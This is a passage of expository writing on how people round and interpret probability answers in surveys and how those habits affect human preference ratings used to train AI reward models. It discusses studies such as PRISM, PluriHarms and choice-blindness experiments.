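In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 respondents to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and to say whether each number was a good estimate or they didn't know the chances. Respondents chose "don't know" more often for answers of 50 than for other numbers. Those with less education and lower numeracy used 50 more, and a mediation analysis attributed this to their saying "don't know" more often. So a 50 from a less numerate person is more likely to mean that they don't know the chances.

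Bruine de Bruin and Carman also found that survival estimates respondents marked "don't know" were less closely related to factors that should affect survival, namely their age, diseases and visits to specialists, as one would expect if people had made up the numbers on the spot.

Most surveys have no such follow-up question. Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, instead looked for contradictions between answers in an American survey from 1999 to 2001. Respondents imagined investing $1,000 in a mutual fund and gave the lowest and highest value it might have a year later. They then gave the percent chance that it would be worth more than certain amounts. Someone who puts the lowest value at $600 should be almost certain that the fund will be worth more than $500. An answer of 50% from this person can hardly reflect a belief about the fund. By this test, at least 65% of the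 50s conveyed no information. Gouret compares this with a 2008 survey that did ask a follow-up question about the stock market. Of the 3,399 people who had answered 50%, 62% said they were unsure about the chances.

Between a quarter and two fifths of the answers that Gouret's test identified as uninformative, depending on the sample, were numbers other than 50, mostly multiples of five or ten. This makes the disappearance of the surplus of 50s in the 1999 studies harder to interpret. Someone who knows nothing about breast cancer may tick 20% simply because it is an option, and researchers then can't tell that the person didn't know. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) therefore had good reason to examine the validity of the answers as well as the number of 50s when they compared response scales in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*.

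### From a rounding habit to an interval

The best data on rounding come from the Health and Retirement Study, which interviews Americans over 50 every two years and asks for many probabilities on a scale from 0 to 100. In more than 56,000 responses to a question about the chance of living to 75 or beyond, 22% were 50, 20% were 0 or 100, 39% were other multiples of ten, and 8% were 25 or 75. Just over 1% were numbers such as 63 or 98 that are not multiples of five.

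A single answer of 70 doesn't show whether the person rounds. In 2010 Manski and Molinari proposed inferring how a person rounds from all of their answers. They classify someone who answers 20, 50, 70 and 90 as rounding to the nearest ten, because every answer is a multiple of ten and some are not 0, 50 or 100. They then replace each answer with an interval, so 70 stands for any belief from 65% to 75%.

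Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, refined this method using seven rounds of the survey, with an average of 107 answers per person. They found that about half of the respondents gave finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle, while only about 5% did the opposite. The new method therefore classifies each person's rounding separately for the ends and the middle. If a person's answers about money are 5, 30, 60 and 85, the 5 becomes 2.5–7.5% and the 85 becomes 82.5–87.5%, but the 30 becomes 25–35% and the 60 becomes 55–65%. The method also requires at least two answers, rather than one, to conclude that a person rounds finely, because an interval that is too narrow may miss the person's belief, while one that is too wide loses information but still contains it.

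Now take a rater who reports the probability that answer A is better than answer B for 200 comparisons, and who uses only 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. Rounding to the nearest 25 gives these intervals:

| Stated probability | Possible belief | Log-odds at face value | Possible log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0–12.5% | minus infinity | below −1.95 |
| 25% | 12.5–37.5% | −1.10 | −1.95 to −0.51 |
| 50% | 37.5–62.5% | 0 | −0.51 to 0.51 |
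| 75% | 62.5–87.5% | 1.10 | 0.51 to 1.95 |
| 100% | 87.5–100% | infinity | above 1.95 |

A developer who takes a 75% answer literally aims for a reward gap of 1.10, although the rater's belief may justify a gap of only half that, or of nearly twice as much. No finite gap can match a 100% answer taken literally, whereas the interval only requires a gap above 1.95. The method doesn't show where in the interval the belief lies, so using the midpoint would be a further assumption.

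Giustinelli and colleagues show how rounding can mislead, using two people who round to the nearest 25%. If they believe 40% and 60%, both report 50%, but if they believe 37% and 38%, they report 25% and 50%. In a preference comparison, the first pair would give the same label despite favoring different answers, and the second pair would give different labels despite agreeing almost perfectly.

Using intervals makes estimates less precise. Suppose the rater with 200 comparisons wrote 50% eighty times, 75% eighty times and 100% forty times. The average is 70% at face value, but the average belief could be anywhere from 57.5% to 80%. Kleinjans and van Soest (2010), in *Nonresponse and Focal Point Answers to Subjective Probability Questions*, point out that Manski and Molinari's intervals for survival chances were large and uninformative.

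Precision also matters more at the ends of the scale, where log-odds change fastest, so it helps that many people round less there. If someone rounds to the nearest five near the ends, 95% means 92.5–97.5%, or log-odds from 2.51 to 3.66. If the same person rounds to the nearest ten in the middle, 60% means 55–65%, or log-odds from 0.20 to 0.62. The interval at 95% is half as wide in percentage points but nearly three times as wide in log-odds.

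An interval corrects only for rounding. A rater whose perception of the scale has a compression of k = 0.5 and whose inner confidence is 80% would aim for about 94%. Rounding to the nearest 25 then gives 100%, and the interval for that answer, 87.5–100%, doesn't contain the inner confidence of 80%.

### Education, cognition and the stability of the habit

People with more education and higher cognitive scores round less. Giustinelli and colleagues found this for questions about health, personal finances and the economy, both in the middle and at the ends of the scale. With cognitive scores held constant, the difference in rounding between people with a graduate degree and people who had not finished high school was about as large as the difference between people more than two standard deviations apart on the cognitive test. Kleinjans and van Soest measured cognition by how many words from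 a list people could recall, and also found less rounding among people with more education and those with better recall.

Very coarse rounding is uncommon in any group. According to the model of Giustinelli and colleagues, among white women in their fifties with a bachelor's degree, 3.1% of those one standard deviation below the average cognitive score answer health questions using only 0, 50 and 100. The share is 1.5% for those one standard deviation above the average. Neither study used a numeracy test in this analysis, so extending the result to numeracy is a plausible inference.

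Round numbers alone are not evidence of poor numeracy. Clements (2021), in *Rounding Behaviour of Professional Macro-Forecasters*, found clear rounding in the probabilities that professional forecasters gave for an economic decline.

Giustinelli and colleagues call the habit remarkably stable over time. They sorted people into seven categories, from those who answered nothing to those who used numbers like 63, and about 80% were in the same or a neighboring category two years later. Much of that agreement would occur by chance, because most people fall into two neighboring categories. Between 2010 and 2012, 81% stayed in the same or a neighboring category, but about 73% would have done so if everyone had drawn a category at random in the observed proportions. For exactly the same category, the figures are 44% and about 32%. The habit therefore persists, but only loosely, though the comparison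 probably understates its stability somewhat because it used only twelve questions per round and a single unusual answer could move a person to another category. Hundreds of labels from one rater would provide much better evidence of a habit.

### How many 50s are rounded beliefs

Kleinjans and van Soest tried to separate rounded 50s from focal ones, using four questions from the same American survey. In their model, a person first decides whether to give a probability, decline to answer, or write 50 to express complete uncertainty. Anyone who gives a probability then rounds it to a multiple of 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50. The two kinds of 50 can be distinguished because a person who rounds to multiples of 50 also turns 20% into 0 and 80% into 100. If coarse rounding explains many of the 50s, there should be many 0s and 100s as well.

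Kleinjans and van Soest attribute almost all 50s to rounding on three questions, about receiving an inheritance, leaving a bequest and working full-time past 62. The exception was a question about the chance that poor health would limit the person's work in the next ten years. Nearly a third of respondents answered 50, but few answered 0 or 100, and the model classified about 22% of all responses as focal. College graduates were about 8 percentage points less likely to give a focal 50 here than otherwise similar people with a high-school education, while word recall made no significant difference. People who tended to give focal 50s also tended to decline to answer, which fits the idea that both express ignorance.

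About 15% of responses to the question about working past 62 were 50s. In the simplest version of the model, which leaves out personal characteristics, focal answers made up 6% of all responses. That would be around two fifths of the 50s, so "almost all" is too strong for this question. The later version of the study, *Rounding, focal point answers and nonresponse to subjective probability questions* (2014), covers six questions and concludes more cautiously that focal 50s matter for some of the probabilities.

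The questions probably explain much of why Gouret found so many more empty 50s. People usually know whether they have a rich relative or any savings to leave, but they may have no idea about next year's stock market. The estimates in *Survey response in probabilistic questions and its impact on inference*, which concerns Dutch workers' expected retirement income, again show substantial rounding but few focal answers.

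The methods also differ. Kleinjans and van Soest assume that only a 50 can be uninformative, which Gouret's results contradict. They also assume a particular bell-shaped distribution of beliefs, cut off at 0 and 100, and treat any 0s and 100s beyond those it predicts as evidence of coarse rounding. But about three quarters of responses to the inheritance question are 0 or 100, and many of the people who gave them may be certain. If the assumed distribution predicts too few certain people, the model will overestimate coarse rounding and attribute too many 50s to it.

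For *Uncertainty and rounding in expectation surveys*, Dovern and Glas (2025) asked households in Germany why they round their answers. The households had divided 100% probability among possible ranges of inflation, and 92% of them used only multiples of five. Of the 2,174 people who gave a main reason for their round numbers, 41% said the numbers were their actual expectations, 24% said they wanted to simplify, and only 14% said they were uncertain about their answer. Those who gave uncertainty as their reason didn't report more uncertain expectations than the others.

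This doesn't show that only 14% of 50s mean "I don't know". Dovern and Glas asked about rounding across a whole set of probabilities, not about single 50s, and respondents could choose only one reason. Someone with a vague belief may also feel that "about 50" is exactly what they think, and therefore choose "actual expectations". Kleinjans and van Soest could count the same vagueness as rounding, since a belief somewhere between 25% and 75% rounds to 50. So the disagreement is partly about how to classify such a person.

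Experiments suggest a larger role for uncertainty than the German answers do. In *Rounding Up* (2026), McMahon, Petersen and Rholes analyze more than 17,000 inflation forecasts that 293 people made in simulated economies. Participants were less certain and rounded more when the economy was more volatile and, to a greater extent, when they lacked a central bank forecast to start from. The researchers also examined a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, in which 45% of new participants rounded their inflation forecasts, compared with about 30% after ten months. These were forecasts of inflation rates, not probabilities, but if raters behave similarly, a developer who infers a rater's habit from the first day of work will overestimate how much that rater rounds later.

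Researchers disagree about how much 50% answers distort results. Kleinjans and van Soest got mostly similar results with and without their corrections, although ignoring rounding and focal answers made education and race seem more important for inheritances and bequests than they were. Gouret found much greater distortion. In one round of the mutual-fund survey, perceived risk explained over 60% of the variation in expected returns once he had removed all answers identified as uninformative. The figure fell to 43% when he put back the uninformative answers that weren't 50s, and to 11% when he also put back the uninformative 50s.

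### Redistributing the surplus

Deleting every answer of 50 would also remove the sincere ones. *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) proposes two procedures for data already collected with an open question. Each estimates how many people would have answered 50 on an explicit numeric scale and redistributes the remaining 50s. The researchers validated both procedures on some of their own data, then applied them to experts' judgments about groundwater pollution.

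Suppose 1,000 people answer an open question, 300 of them write 50%, and the other 700 answers average 70%. The overall average is 64%. If only 10% of the people would have chosen 50% on an explicit scale, 200 of the 50% answers are surplus. One simple correction redistributes them in proportion to the other answers, which raises the overall average to 68%.

This calculation assumes that the explicit scale would have produced the same share of 50s in this group as in the group used for the estimate, and that the 200 people would otherwise have answered like the 700. The second assumption is doubtful, because people who use 50 for "don't know" tend to be less educated and less numerate. They may also have no belief to recover, in which case the extra four points come from other people's opinions. Redistribution may correct an average over a thousand survey answers, but it can't identify which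 individual 50s were surplus, so a developer who trains on individual comparisons still wouldn't know how to treat each label.

### What a tie can mean

A rater who writes 50 or presses "tie" may do so for any of the reasons that survey respondents have, although the surveys covered health and money rather than AI answers. A respondent who knows nothing about breast cancer and puts the risk at 50% is badly wrong, because the event is rare. But when a rater can't judge two AI answers, it is reasonable to give a 50% chance that A is better, and this 50 is a correct report of the rater's confidence. A developer who takes it to mean that the answers are equally good is misreading it.

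If two answers give the same advice in slightly different words, they may be equally good, and a soft label of 0.5 is then correct. The label is also useful, because the developer can infer from it that the reward gap should be close to zero.

But in the earlier example of the two drug doses, a rater without medical training may also write 50. The same label of 0.5 would then train the reward model to score a safe and a dangerous answer alike. It makes more sense to treat the judgment as missing and give the comparison to someone with medical knowledge. Simply dropping such comparisons would remove the ones that raters find hardest from the data. If less numerate raters use 50 for "don't know" more often, as the less numerate respondents in Bruine de Bruin and Carman's study did, it would also discard more of their labels than other raters'.

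A rater may also press "tie" to avoid judging, for example when both answers help a user stalk someone and the rater thinks neither should exist. The tie is harmless in that neither answer deserves a higher score, but it doesn't record that both are unacceptable. The developer needs a separate mark or a grade for each answer to capture that. Refusal can also have more ordinary causes. In the German survey, 7% of those who explained their round numbers wanted to save time, and 4% would have preferred not to answer. A tie from a rater in a hurry is best treated as missing data.

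Finally, the rater may have a slight preference but round it to 50. For a rater who uses only multiples of 25, an answer of 50 is compatible with any reward gap between −0.51 and 0.51, so a developer can use that range as the target instead of exactly zero.

A follow-up question like the one in the 2008 survey could separate "equally good" from "can't tell" when the rater gives the label. For existing data, a developer has to rely on patterns in the ratings. If a rater's ties are mostly on medical questions where other raters agree on a winner, the rater probably doesn't know enough to judge them. If nearly everyone with relevant knowledge calls the same pair a tie, the answers are probably equally good. A rater who uses only 0, 50 and 100 is probably rounding.

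Removing the middle option, as Anthropic did with its eight-point scale, eliminates the ambiguous label, but a rater who can't tell which answer is better then has to pick one. A rating of "A slightly better" may therefore have been chosen at random.

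## Likert ratings and differences between raters in preference datasets

Likert ratings, named after the psychologist Rensis Likert, are ratings on a short scale of ordered steps, such as LMArena's five-point scale. A rater who ticks "A slightly better" on such a scale doesn't need to choose a percentage, but still has to decide where "slightly" ends and "much" begins.

### How a judgment becomes a category

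Statisticians describe such ratings with an ordered-category model. The rater forms an inner judgment, z, of how much better A is than B. The rater then compares z with personal cut-points, which mark where one category ends and the next begins. Five categories need four cut-points, and the rater gives category k if

c_(k−1) < z ≤ c_k

The inner judgment varies a little from one occasion to the next. If it varies around an average m with the same kind of noise as in the Bradley-Terry formula, the chance of an answer above a cut-point c is

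P(answer above c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(m − c)))

With a single cut-point at zero, this is the Bradley-Terry formula itself, and m is the reward gap.

Suppose two raters both judge A better than B by 2 on average, and both call anything between −0.5 and 0.5 a tie. A cautious rater says "much better" only above 3.5, while an emphatic rater says it from 1.2 upwards. They would answer as follows (rounded):

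| Answer | Cautious rater | Emphatic rater |
|---|---|---|
| A much better | 18% | 69% |
| A slightly better | 64% | 13% |
| Tie | 11% | 11% |
| B slightly or much better | 8% | 8% |

The formula depends only on the distance between the judgment and the cut-point, so a single "much better" doesn't show whether the rater strongly preferred A or uses the phrase freely. Halving all of a rater's cut-points has the same effect on the labels as doubling all of their inner judgments. The log-odds slope is ambiguous in the same way on a percentage scale. Statistical models can estimate cut-points from many labels, but only with assumptions about the judgments behind those labels.

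Psychologists call a stable habit of this kind a response style. A rater whose cut-points all lie close to zero often uses the ends of the scale, and a rater with a wide tie zone often uses the middle. When raters grade single answers, a rater's cut-points may also all be shifted in one direction, which makes the rater lenient or strict.

The difference between the cautious and the emphatic rater disappears if the developer keeps only their choices, as Lambert says almost everyone does, because both choose A equally often. Differences between raters have more effect on grades for single answers. If a strict rater gives A three points and a lenient rater gives B four, B looks better even if both raters would have preferred A. Comparing two grades from the same rater removes the effect of constant strictness or leniency, but not of a habit of exaggerating differences.

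### Whether words make numeracy matter less

Numeracy probably matters less when the categories are labeled with words. The rater doesn't need to know that 70% means seven times in ten, and a compressed perception of numbers doesn't directly explain distortions in the ratings, because there are no numbers to perceive. But while factual questions can show whether a rater's 70% is calibrated, there is no correct meaning of "slightly" to check a rater against. Understanding the labels also depends on language skills, which may favor different raters.

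The survey evidence is mixed. Less numerate people more often write 50% to mean "don't know", and the same habit could lead raters to press "tie". However, the surplus of 50s disappeared when people saw explicit response options, as they do on a Likert scale. A short scale still doesn't guarantee good calibration. Among Dutch participants who judged a drug trial, the less numerate were more often overconfident even on a seven-step scale, though that problem required comparing fractions. So numeracy probably matters less with verbal categories, but these results don't show how much less.

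Some scales use words as labels but record numbers. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which raters moved a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid it so that earlier scores wouldn't influence later ones. A rater who has trouble placing 71 on a number line might do well here, since the task only requires choosing a position. The difficulty returns when a researcher assumes the scores are equally spaced, so that for every rater a move from 50 to 60 means as much as one from 85 to 95.

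Kirk and colleagues chose the slider because it lets people express how strongly they prefer an answer, and because researchers can turn ratings into rankings but not the reverse. They concede that using the slider takes more mental effort than ranking, which adds noise, and that scores are harder to compare between people.

### PRISM and PluriHarms

PRISM contains 68,371 model responses scored by 1,500 people born in 75 countries and recruited through Prolific. Each person held up to six conversations with AI models on topics they chose. At the start of a conversation, up to four models replied to the same message and the person scored every reply. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, giving two replies at each turn.

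For the other dataset, PluriHarms, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI system, imagining that the AI would give a helpful and accurate answer. The scale ran from 0, illustrated by a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, illustrated by one about trafficking children. These examples gave everyone the same end points, but raters had to use their own values to decide whether a doubtful request deserved 40 or 70. Most of the requests were doubtful by design, because the researchers wanted to study disagreement.

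Both datasets record who gave each rating, so researchers can compare one person's ratings with each other. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used the datasets to argue that many ratings may not express a preference.

### How consistently people rate similar prompts

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical prompts. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same request twice. The two scores differed by 15 points or more, which they counted as inconsistent, in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

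The PRISM figure is hard to interpret because people scored replies, but the similarity threshold applied to prompts. Of the 136 pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had nearly identical replies. In the other 71, the person may have liked one reply better. In 44 of those 65 pairs, both replies also came from the same model, and the scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers had selected all 44 for being inconsistent, so they don't show how often people change their score for the same reply.

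An appendix gives very different totals for PRISM. At the same similarity threshold of 0.9, it lists 43,933 pairs, 55% of them inconsistent. This may be because the larger count includes pairs of different replies to the same message. Four replies form six pairs, so PRISM's 8,011 opening turns could supply up to about 48,000 such pairs. Raters were meant to give those replies different scores. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs, which fits the larger count much better than the smaller one. The 56% figure is therefore weak evidence that the typical rater is unreliable.

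In PluriHarms, the 673 comparisons come from only seven pairs of requests. One researcher judged three of the pairs to be equivalent and one request in each of the other four to be more harmful. For example, one request asks how to win the trust of children under 12 online, and its partner asks the same about teenagers aged 14 to 16. If a rater scores the request about younger children 20 points higher, the difference follows the expected order but still counts towards the 240. The appendix shows that about 106 of the 240 differences were in the expected direction and larger than 15 points.

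A stricter count gives 78 clear inconsistencies, or 12%. In 47 of these, the scores for equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points, and in 31, the rater scored the less harmful request more than 15 points higher. Some of the 47 are debatable. One rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests about manipulating a nuclear reactor that differ in technical wording. But the average scores also differed, at 80 and 65, so raters seem to have found one request more alarming. They may have been reacting to superficial wording or noticed a difference that the researcher thought unimportant. Two questions about finding weaknesses in software had almost equal averages (48 and 49), yet 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart, which looks more like instability in individual raters' scoring.

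A fixed 15-point threshold is also easier to cross for someone who uses the whole scale than for someone who stays between 40 and 60. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore tried a threshold based on how much each person's scores usually differed within a pair. In a larger set of 3,000 PluriHarms pairs, with a looser similarity requirement, this reduced the inconsistent share from 37% to 31%, so differences in how widely people spread their scores seem to explain only a small part of the inconsistency.

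### What the inconsistent ratings may mean

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 repeated PRISM ratings by their likely cause. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no real opinion. For example, one person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They classed 14 as constructed preferences, which a person forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind. In one case, a person scored a neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive. Four cases looked like inattention or confusion, such as a score of 91 for a reply that only repeated the user's message. They classed the last as a real but unsettled opinion.

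This classification depends on the researchers' judgment about whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the reply. They classified all 18 cases with greetings, thanks and similar remarks as non-attitudes, which follows almost directly from assuming that nobody has preferences about such things. But people scored each reply alongside others, so a plain greeting might reasonably get 10 next to a much warmer one and 100 next to an irrelevant reply. A rater may also have judged the same reply differently after a different conversation. The researchers acknowledge that others might classify borderline cases differently, and that they can't tell from the scores what people were thinking.

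Stable cut-points alone can't explain any of these 44 cases, since a person who always uses the scale the same way should give the same reply the same score. Erratic use of the scale could explain them, and it may also explain part of the less numerate participants' irregular calibration in Uppsala. If less numerate people use sliders erratically too, poor numeracy would show up in PRISM as inconsistency. A lack of opinion could also produce inconsistency, and the 44 cases give no way to tell which is the cause.

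### Less consistent raters and lower harm scores

The study's best-known results concern its consequences for safety labels and use a different measure of consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated the variance of each person's scores within a theme. They divided this by the variance expected for random sets of the same number of that person's scores. A ratio of 0.5 means the person's scores vary half as much within a theme as they do in general, and a ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference.

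Raters with a ratio below the median gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the others, and the correlation between the ratio and a person's average score was −0.65. The researchers conclude that less consistent raters are systematically more permissive. The measure doesn't clearly support this, because requests on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose a theme contains five requests about weapons, from a question about the legal steps for buying a gun to a plan for smuggling. A rater who objects to the whole subject might give 85, 90, 90, 95 and 95, while one who looks closely at each request might give 5, 30, 50, 80 and 95. If their scores on other themes vary equally, the second rater gets a higher inconsistency ratio and a lower average, even though that rater is making finer distinctions and may be perfectly consistent.

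The researchers simulated small panels to see how this could affect training data. For each request, they repeatedly drew five raters and called the request harmful if most of them scored it above 50. According to the main text, filtering out the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests. The appendix reports that drawing panels only from the more consistent half changed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%), and drawing them only from the less consistent half changed another 11. Together these make 28 requests, or about 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure appears to combine both comparisons.

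Even 11% is a noticeable effect, but it doesn't show that filtering improves the labels. Verdicts also changed when the panels kept only the supposedly worse raters. Verdicts on borderline requests change easily, and PluriHarms has an unusually large number of these requests. Without correct answers to compare against, we can't tell which half of the raters was right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

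### Education and numeracy among the measured traits

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether personal traits could predict which raters are inconsistent. For PluriHarms, the traits were race, gender, sexual orientation, age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use, experience of online abuse and three psychological factors. Together they explained very little of the inconsistency. The coefficient for education was 0.008 (standard error 0.009), which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers report a similar result for PRISM and conclude that simple screening for inconsistent raters won't work.

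Li and colleagues did not test participants' numeracy for PluriHarms. They measured moral views, empathy, imagination and familiarity with AI, and checked that participants could read English well. The PRISM survey asked about education and proficiency in English. The conclusion about screening therefore applies only to the traits the researchers had data on, and a numeracy test could still work better.

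Education is a poor substitute for such a test, because numeracy varies widely among people with the same schooling. The PluriHarms analysis also had only 97 raters. In Uppsala, numeracy predicted overconfidence with a coefficient of about 0.2, and a sample of 97 would miss a link of that size almost half the time. Most importantly, the analysis predicts how much scores vary within a theme, and a rater who always says "much better" where others say "slightly better" can be completely consistent despite having a strong response style. The lack of a link with education is therefore weak evidence about whether education, let alone numeracy, affects where people put their cut-points.

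Li and colleagues found that more educated raters gave lower harm scores, as did men and liberals, while people with more experience of online abuse gave higher ones. Raters' traits explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, compared with 27% for features of the requests. Li and colleagues interpret such patterns as differences in values and perspective. They may be right, but less educated raters might instead use higher numbers for the same degree of concern. The study's six reference requests, three plainly harmless and three plainly dangerous, could help distinguish these explanations. If less educated raters also gave higher scores to the harmless ones, such as a question about improving a résumé, scale use would be a likelier explanation than values.

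A similar ambiguity affects the study's tests of personalized AI, in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 predicted how each person would score 50 new requests. The model's average error was 25 points when it was given the group's average scores for 100 other requests, and 20 points when it was given the person's own scores. Li and colleagues credit the improvement to people's individual ways of weighing harms, but the scores also reflect whether a person tends to use high or low numbers. When the model instead received a written summary of the person's values, the error was 23 points. Such a summary contains little about how someone uses a scale, so part of the gain from seeing the scores may have come from learning the person's response style.

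### Swapped choices

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives some reason to distrust raters' explanations of what their ratings meant. In its experiment, 50 Prolific workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better one in each pair. For some pairs, the next page showed the chosen answer and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the rejected answer instead, under a heading stating that the participant had selected it. Participants failed to object in 182 of 200 cases (91%), and 39 of the 50 never objected. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and earlier experiments found it with photographs of faces.

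In one case, a participant chose an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer as specific and accurate, although it described Lucifer as a planet.

The 91% figure does not measure how many preferences are unstable, because participants saw only one answer when they explained their choice and had to notice the swap from memory. Some also noticed without objecting, as nine people who never mentioned the manipulation during the task described it in a questionnaire afterwards. In the swapped cases, 34.5% of explanations matched the participant's original choice and 21% matched the substitute. Another 35.5% were too vague to match either, such as "Good response. I like it".

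Wu also didn't ask anyone to make the same choice again, which would have tested stability directly. Participants only chose between two answers, so the experiment doesn't show how stable people's use of a rating scale is. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so many of the pairs were probably similar in quality, which makes a swap easier to miss. The experiment's most useful lesson for preference data is that a fluent explanation doesn't prove the rater had a firm preference.

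### Four causes of disagreement

Two raters can disagree because they have different values, because they read the criterion differently, because one of them wasn't paying attention, or because they use the scale differently. A developer would want to preserve differences in values, while clearer instructions may resolve different readings of the question. Careless answers should go, and the distortion from scale use is what a correction for response style should remove. The causes leave partly different traces in the data:

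| Cause | Example | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Different values | Raters disagree about whether an AI should ever discuss methods of self-harm | The disagreement is stable and limited to certain subjects, and it remains after the developer defines the criterion |
| Different readings | "Helpful" means informative to one rater and comforting to another | The disagreement is stable but shrinks when the developer defines the word |
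| Inattention | A rater gives a high score to a reply that only repeats the question | The rater's scores change on repetition, and the rater also misses obvious errors |
| Different scale use | Raters agree on the order of five answers, but one spreads the scores much more widely | The same pattern appears across subjects, including answers on which everyone agrees |

Differences in scale use can't explain why one rater says that A is better and another says that B is. Different cut-points between "slightly" and "much" only change how strong a preference appears, and the width of the tie zone only changes whether a weak preference counts as a tie. *Diverging Preferences*, which studies disagreements about which answer is better, accordingly sorts their sources into unclear tasks, the style of the answers, refusals and errors, with no class for scale use.

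A different standard is easy to mistake for a different use of the scale. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists grade 360 AI answers to mental-health questions on eight five-point scales. The psychiatrists had written descriptions of every step and 90 minutes of joint practice. One scale, boundaries, measured how clearly an answer recognized the limits of an AI. On that scale, one psychiatrist gave four points to 170 answers, and another gave two points to 163 of them. Anyone who saw only the numbers would probably conclude that the second psychiatrist had higher cut-points, and might add two points to correct for them.

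The interviews suggest, however, that the two psychiatrists applied different standards. The stricter one gave high grades only to answers that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and recommended professional help. Adding two points would therefore have hidden a real disagreement about what an AI should tell its users. The interviews came after the rating, so the psychiatrists may have been partly rationalizing, as people did in Wu's experiment. But their grades support the same explanation. The psychiatrist who gave the lowest grades for boundaries gave the highest on both scales for potential harm, which a general preference for low numbers can't explain.

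### Data that would isolate numeracy

Numeracy could affect several of these causes. A less numerate rater may use the scale differently, misunderstand what the numbers refer to, or give up on a tedious numerical task and click at random. To separate these effects, researchers would need to test every rater's numeracy and also measure general reasoning, reading and education. All raters would have to judge the same set of answers, and rate some of the answers twice with many others in between. The set should include anchor items, which are answers whose quality is beyond dispute, because differences in raters' values are unlikely to explain different scores on these items.

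The researchers should also assign raters at random to different response formats, such as a percentage, a scale labelled with words or a slider without numbers, so that raters' values and numeracy are about the same in each group. If trouble with numbers causes the distortion, less numerate raters should differ from the others most when they type percentages and less when they choose between words. Their simple choices between A and B should differ little from the others' in any format. If the gap is equally large with words, reasoning ability, effort or a different standard becomes a more plausible explanation.

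Such a study would have to be larger than PluriHarms. It would need about 175 raters to have an 80% chance of detecting a link as strong as the one in Uppsala, and considerably more to compare that link between formats. A simpler first step would be to invite the PluriHarms raters back for the three-minute Berlin test. They all scored the same 150 requests and the six reference requests, so researchers could check whether less numerate people use the ends of the scale more often. With only 100 people and a single format, researchers couldn't establish that numeracy was the cause.

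## Judging answers that contain numbers

A rater who only chooses between two answers may still have to understand a number, even without having to produce one. Suppose a patient asks how often a drug causes nausea, and answer A says 5% while answer B says 1 in 20. Or suppose the patient asks about an operation, and A says 95% of patients survive while B says 5% die. If the answers are otherwise identical, neither deserves a higher score. But a rater may choose one because they find its wording clearer or less alarming, and a hard label doesn't record why.

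People react differently to equivalent numbers. According to *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, a risk seems lowest as a percentage and progressively higher as "x out of 100", "x out of 1,000" and "1 in x". Specialists also react differently depending on the format. Peters, in *Numeracy and the Perception and Communication of Risk* (2008), describes an experiment in which forensic psychologists and psychiatrists decided whether to discharge a mental patient. When they read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused, compared with 21% when they read that such patients had a 20% chance of doing so. So a company can't count on subject experts to avoid the problem.

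### Wording and numeracy

In *Numeracy and decision making* (2006), Peters, Västfjäll and colleagues tested whether such effects depend on numeracy. In one experiment, people rated the exam performance of five students from −3 (very poor) to +3 (very good). Some read that a student named Emily got 74% of her exam right, and others that she got 26% wrong. The first group rated her higher, and the gap was wider among less numerate people, even after the researchers adjusted for self-reported scores on the SAT, an American university admission test. Their explanation is that numerate readers convert 74% right into 26% wrong and consider both, while less numerate readers respond to whichever version they see.

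In another experiment, participants judged how dangerous a patient called Mr. Jones would be after leaving the hospital. They read that either "10%" or "10" of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, a difference of only a percent sign. Peters reports in *Numeracy and risk perception* that, on a scale starting at 1, less numerate people rated the risk at 2.5 with the percent sign and 3.7 without it. Highly numerate people rated it at 3.9 and 3.8, respectively. Neither reaction was a mistake, since there is no correct feeling about a 10% risk. The experiment had only 46 participants.

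The jelly-bean experiment did have a right answer. People could win a prize by drawing a colored bean from one of two bowls. The first held 100 beans, 9 of them colored, and the second held 10 beans, 1 of them colored. The chance of winning was 9% with the first bowl and 10% with the second, yet 33% of the less numerate chose the first, compared with 5% of the highly numerate. Psychologists call this preference for the larger count "ratio bias." Of the three experiments, this one most resembles preference rating, because people could compare both options side by side.

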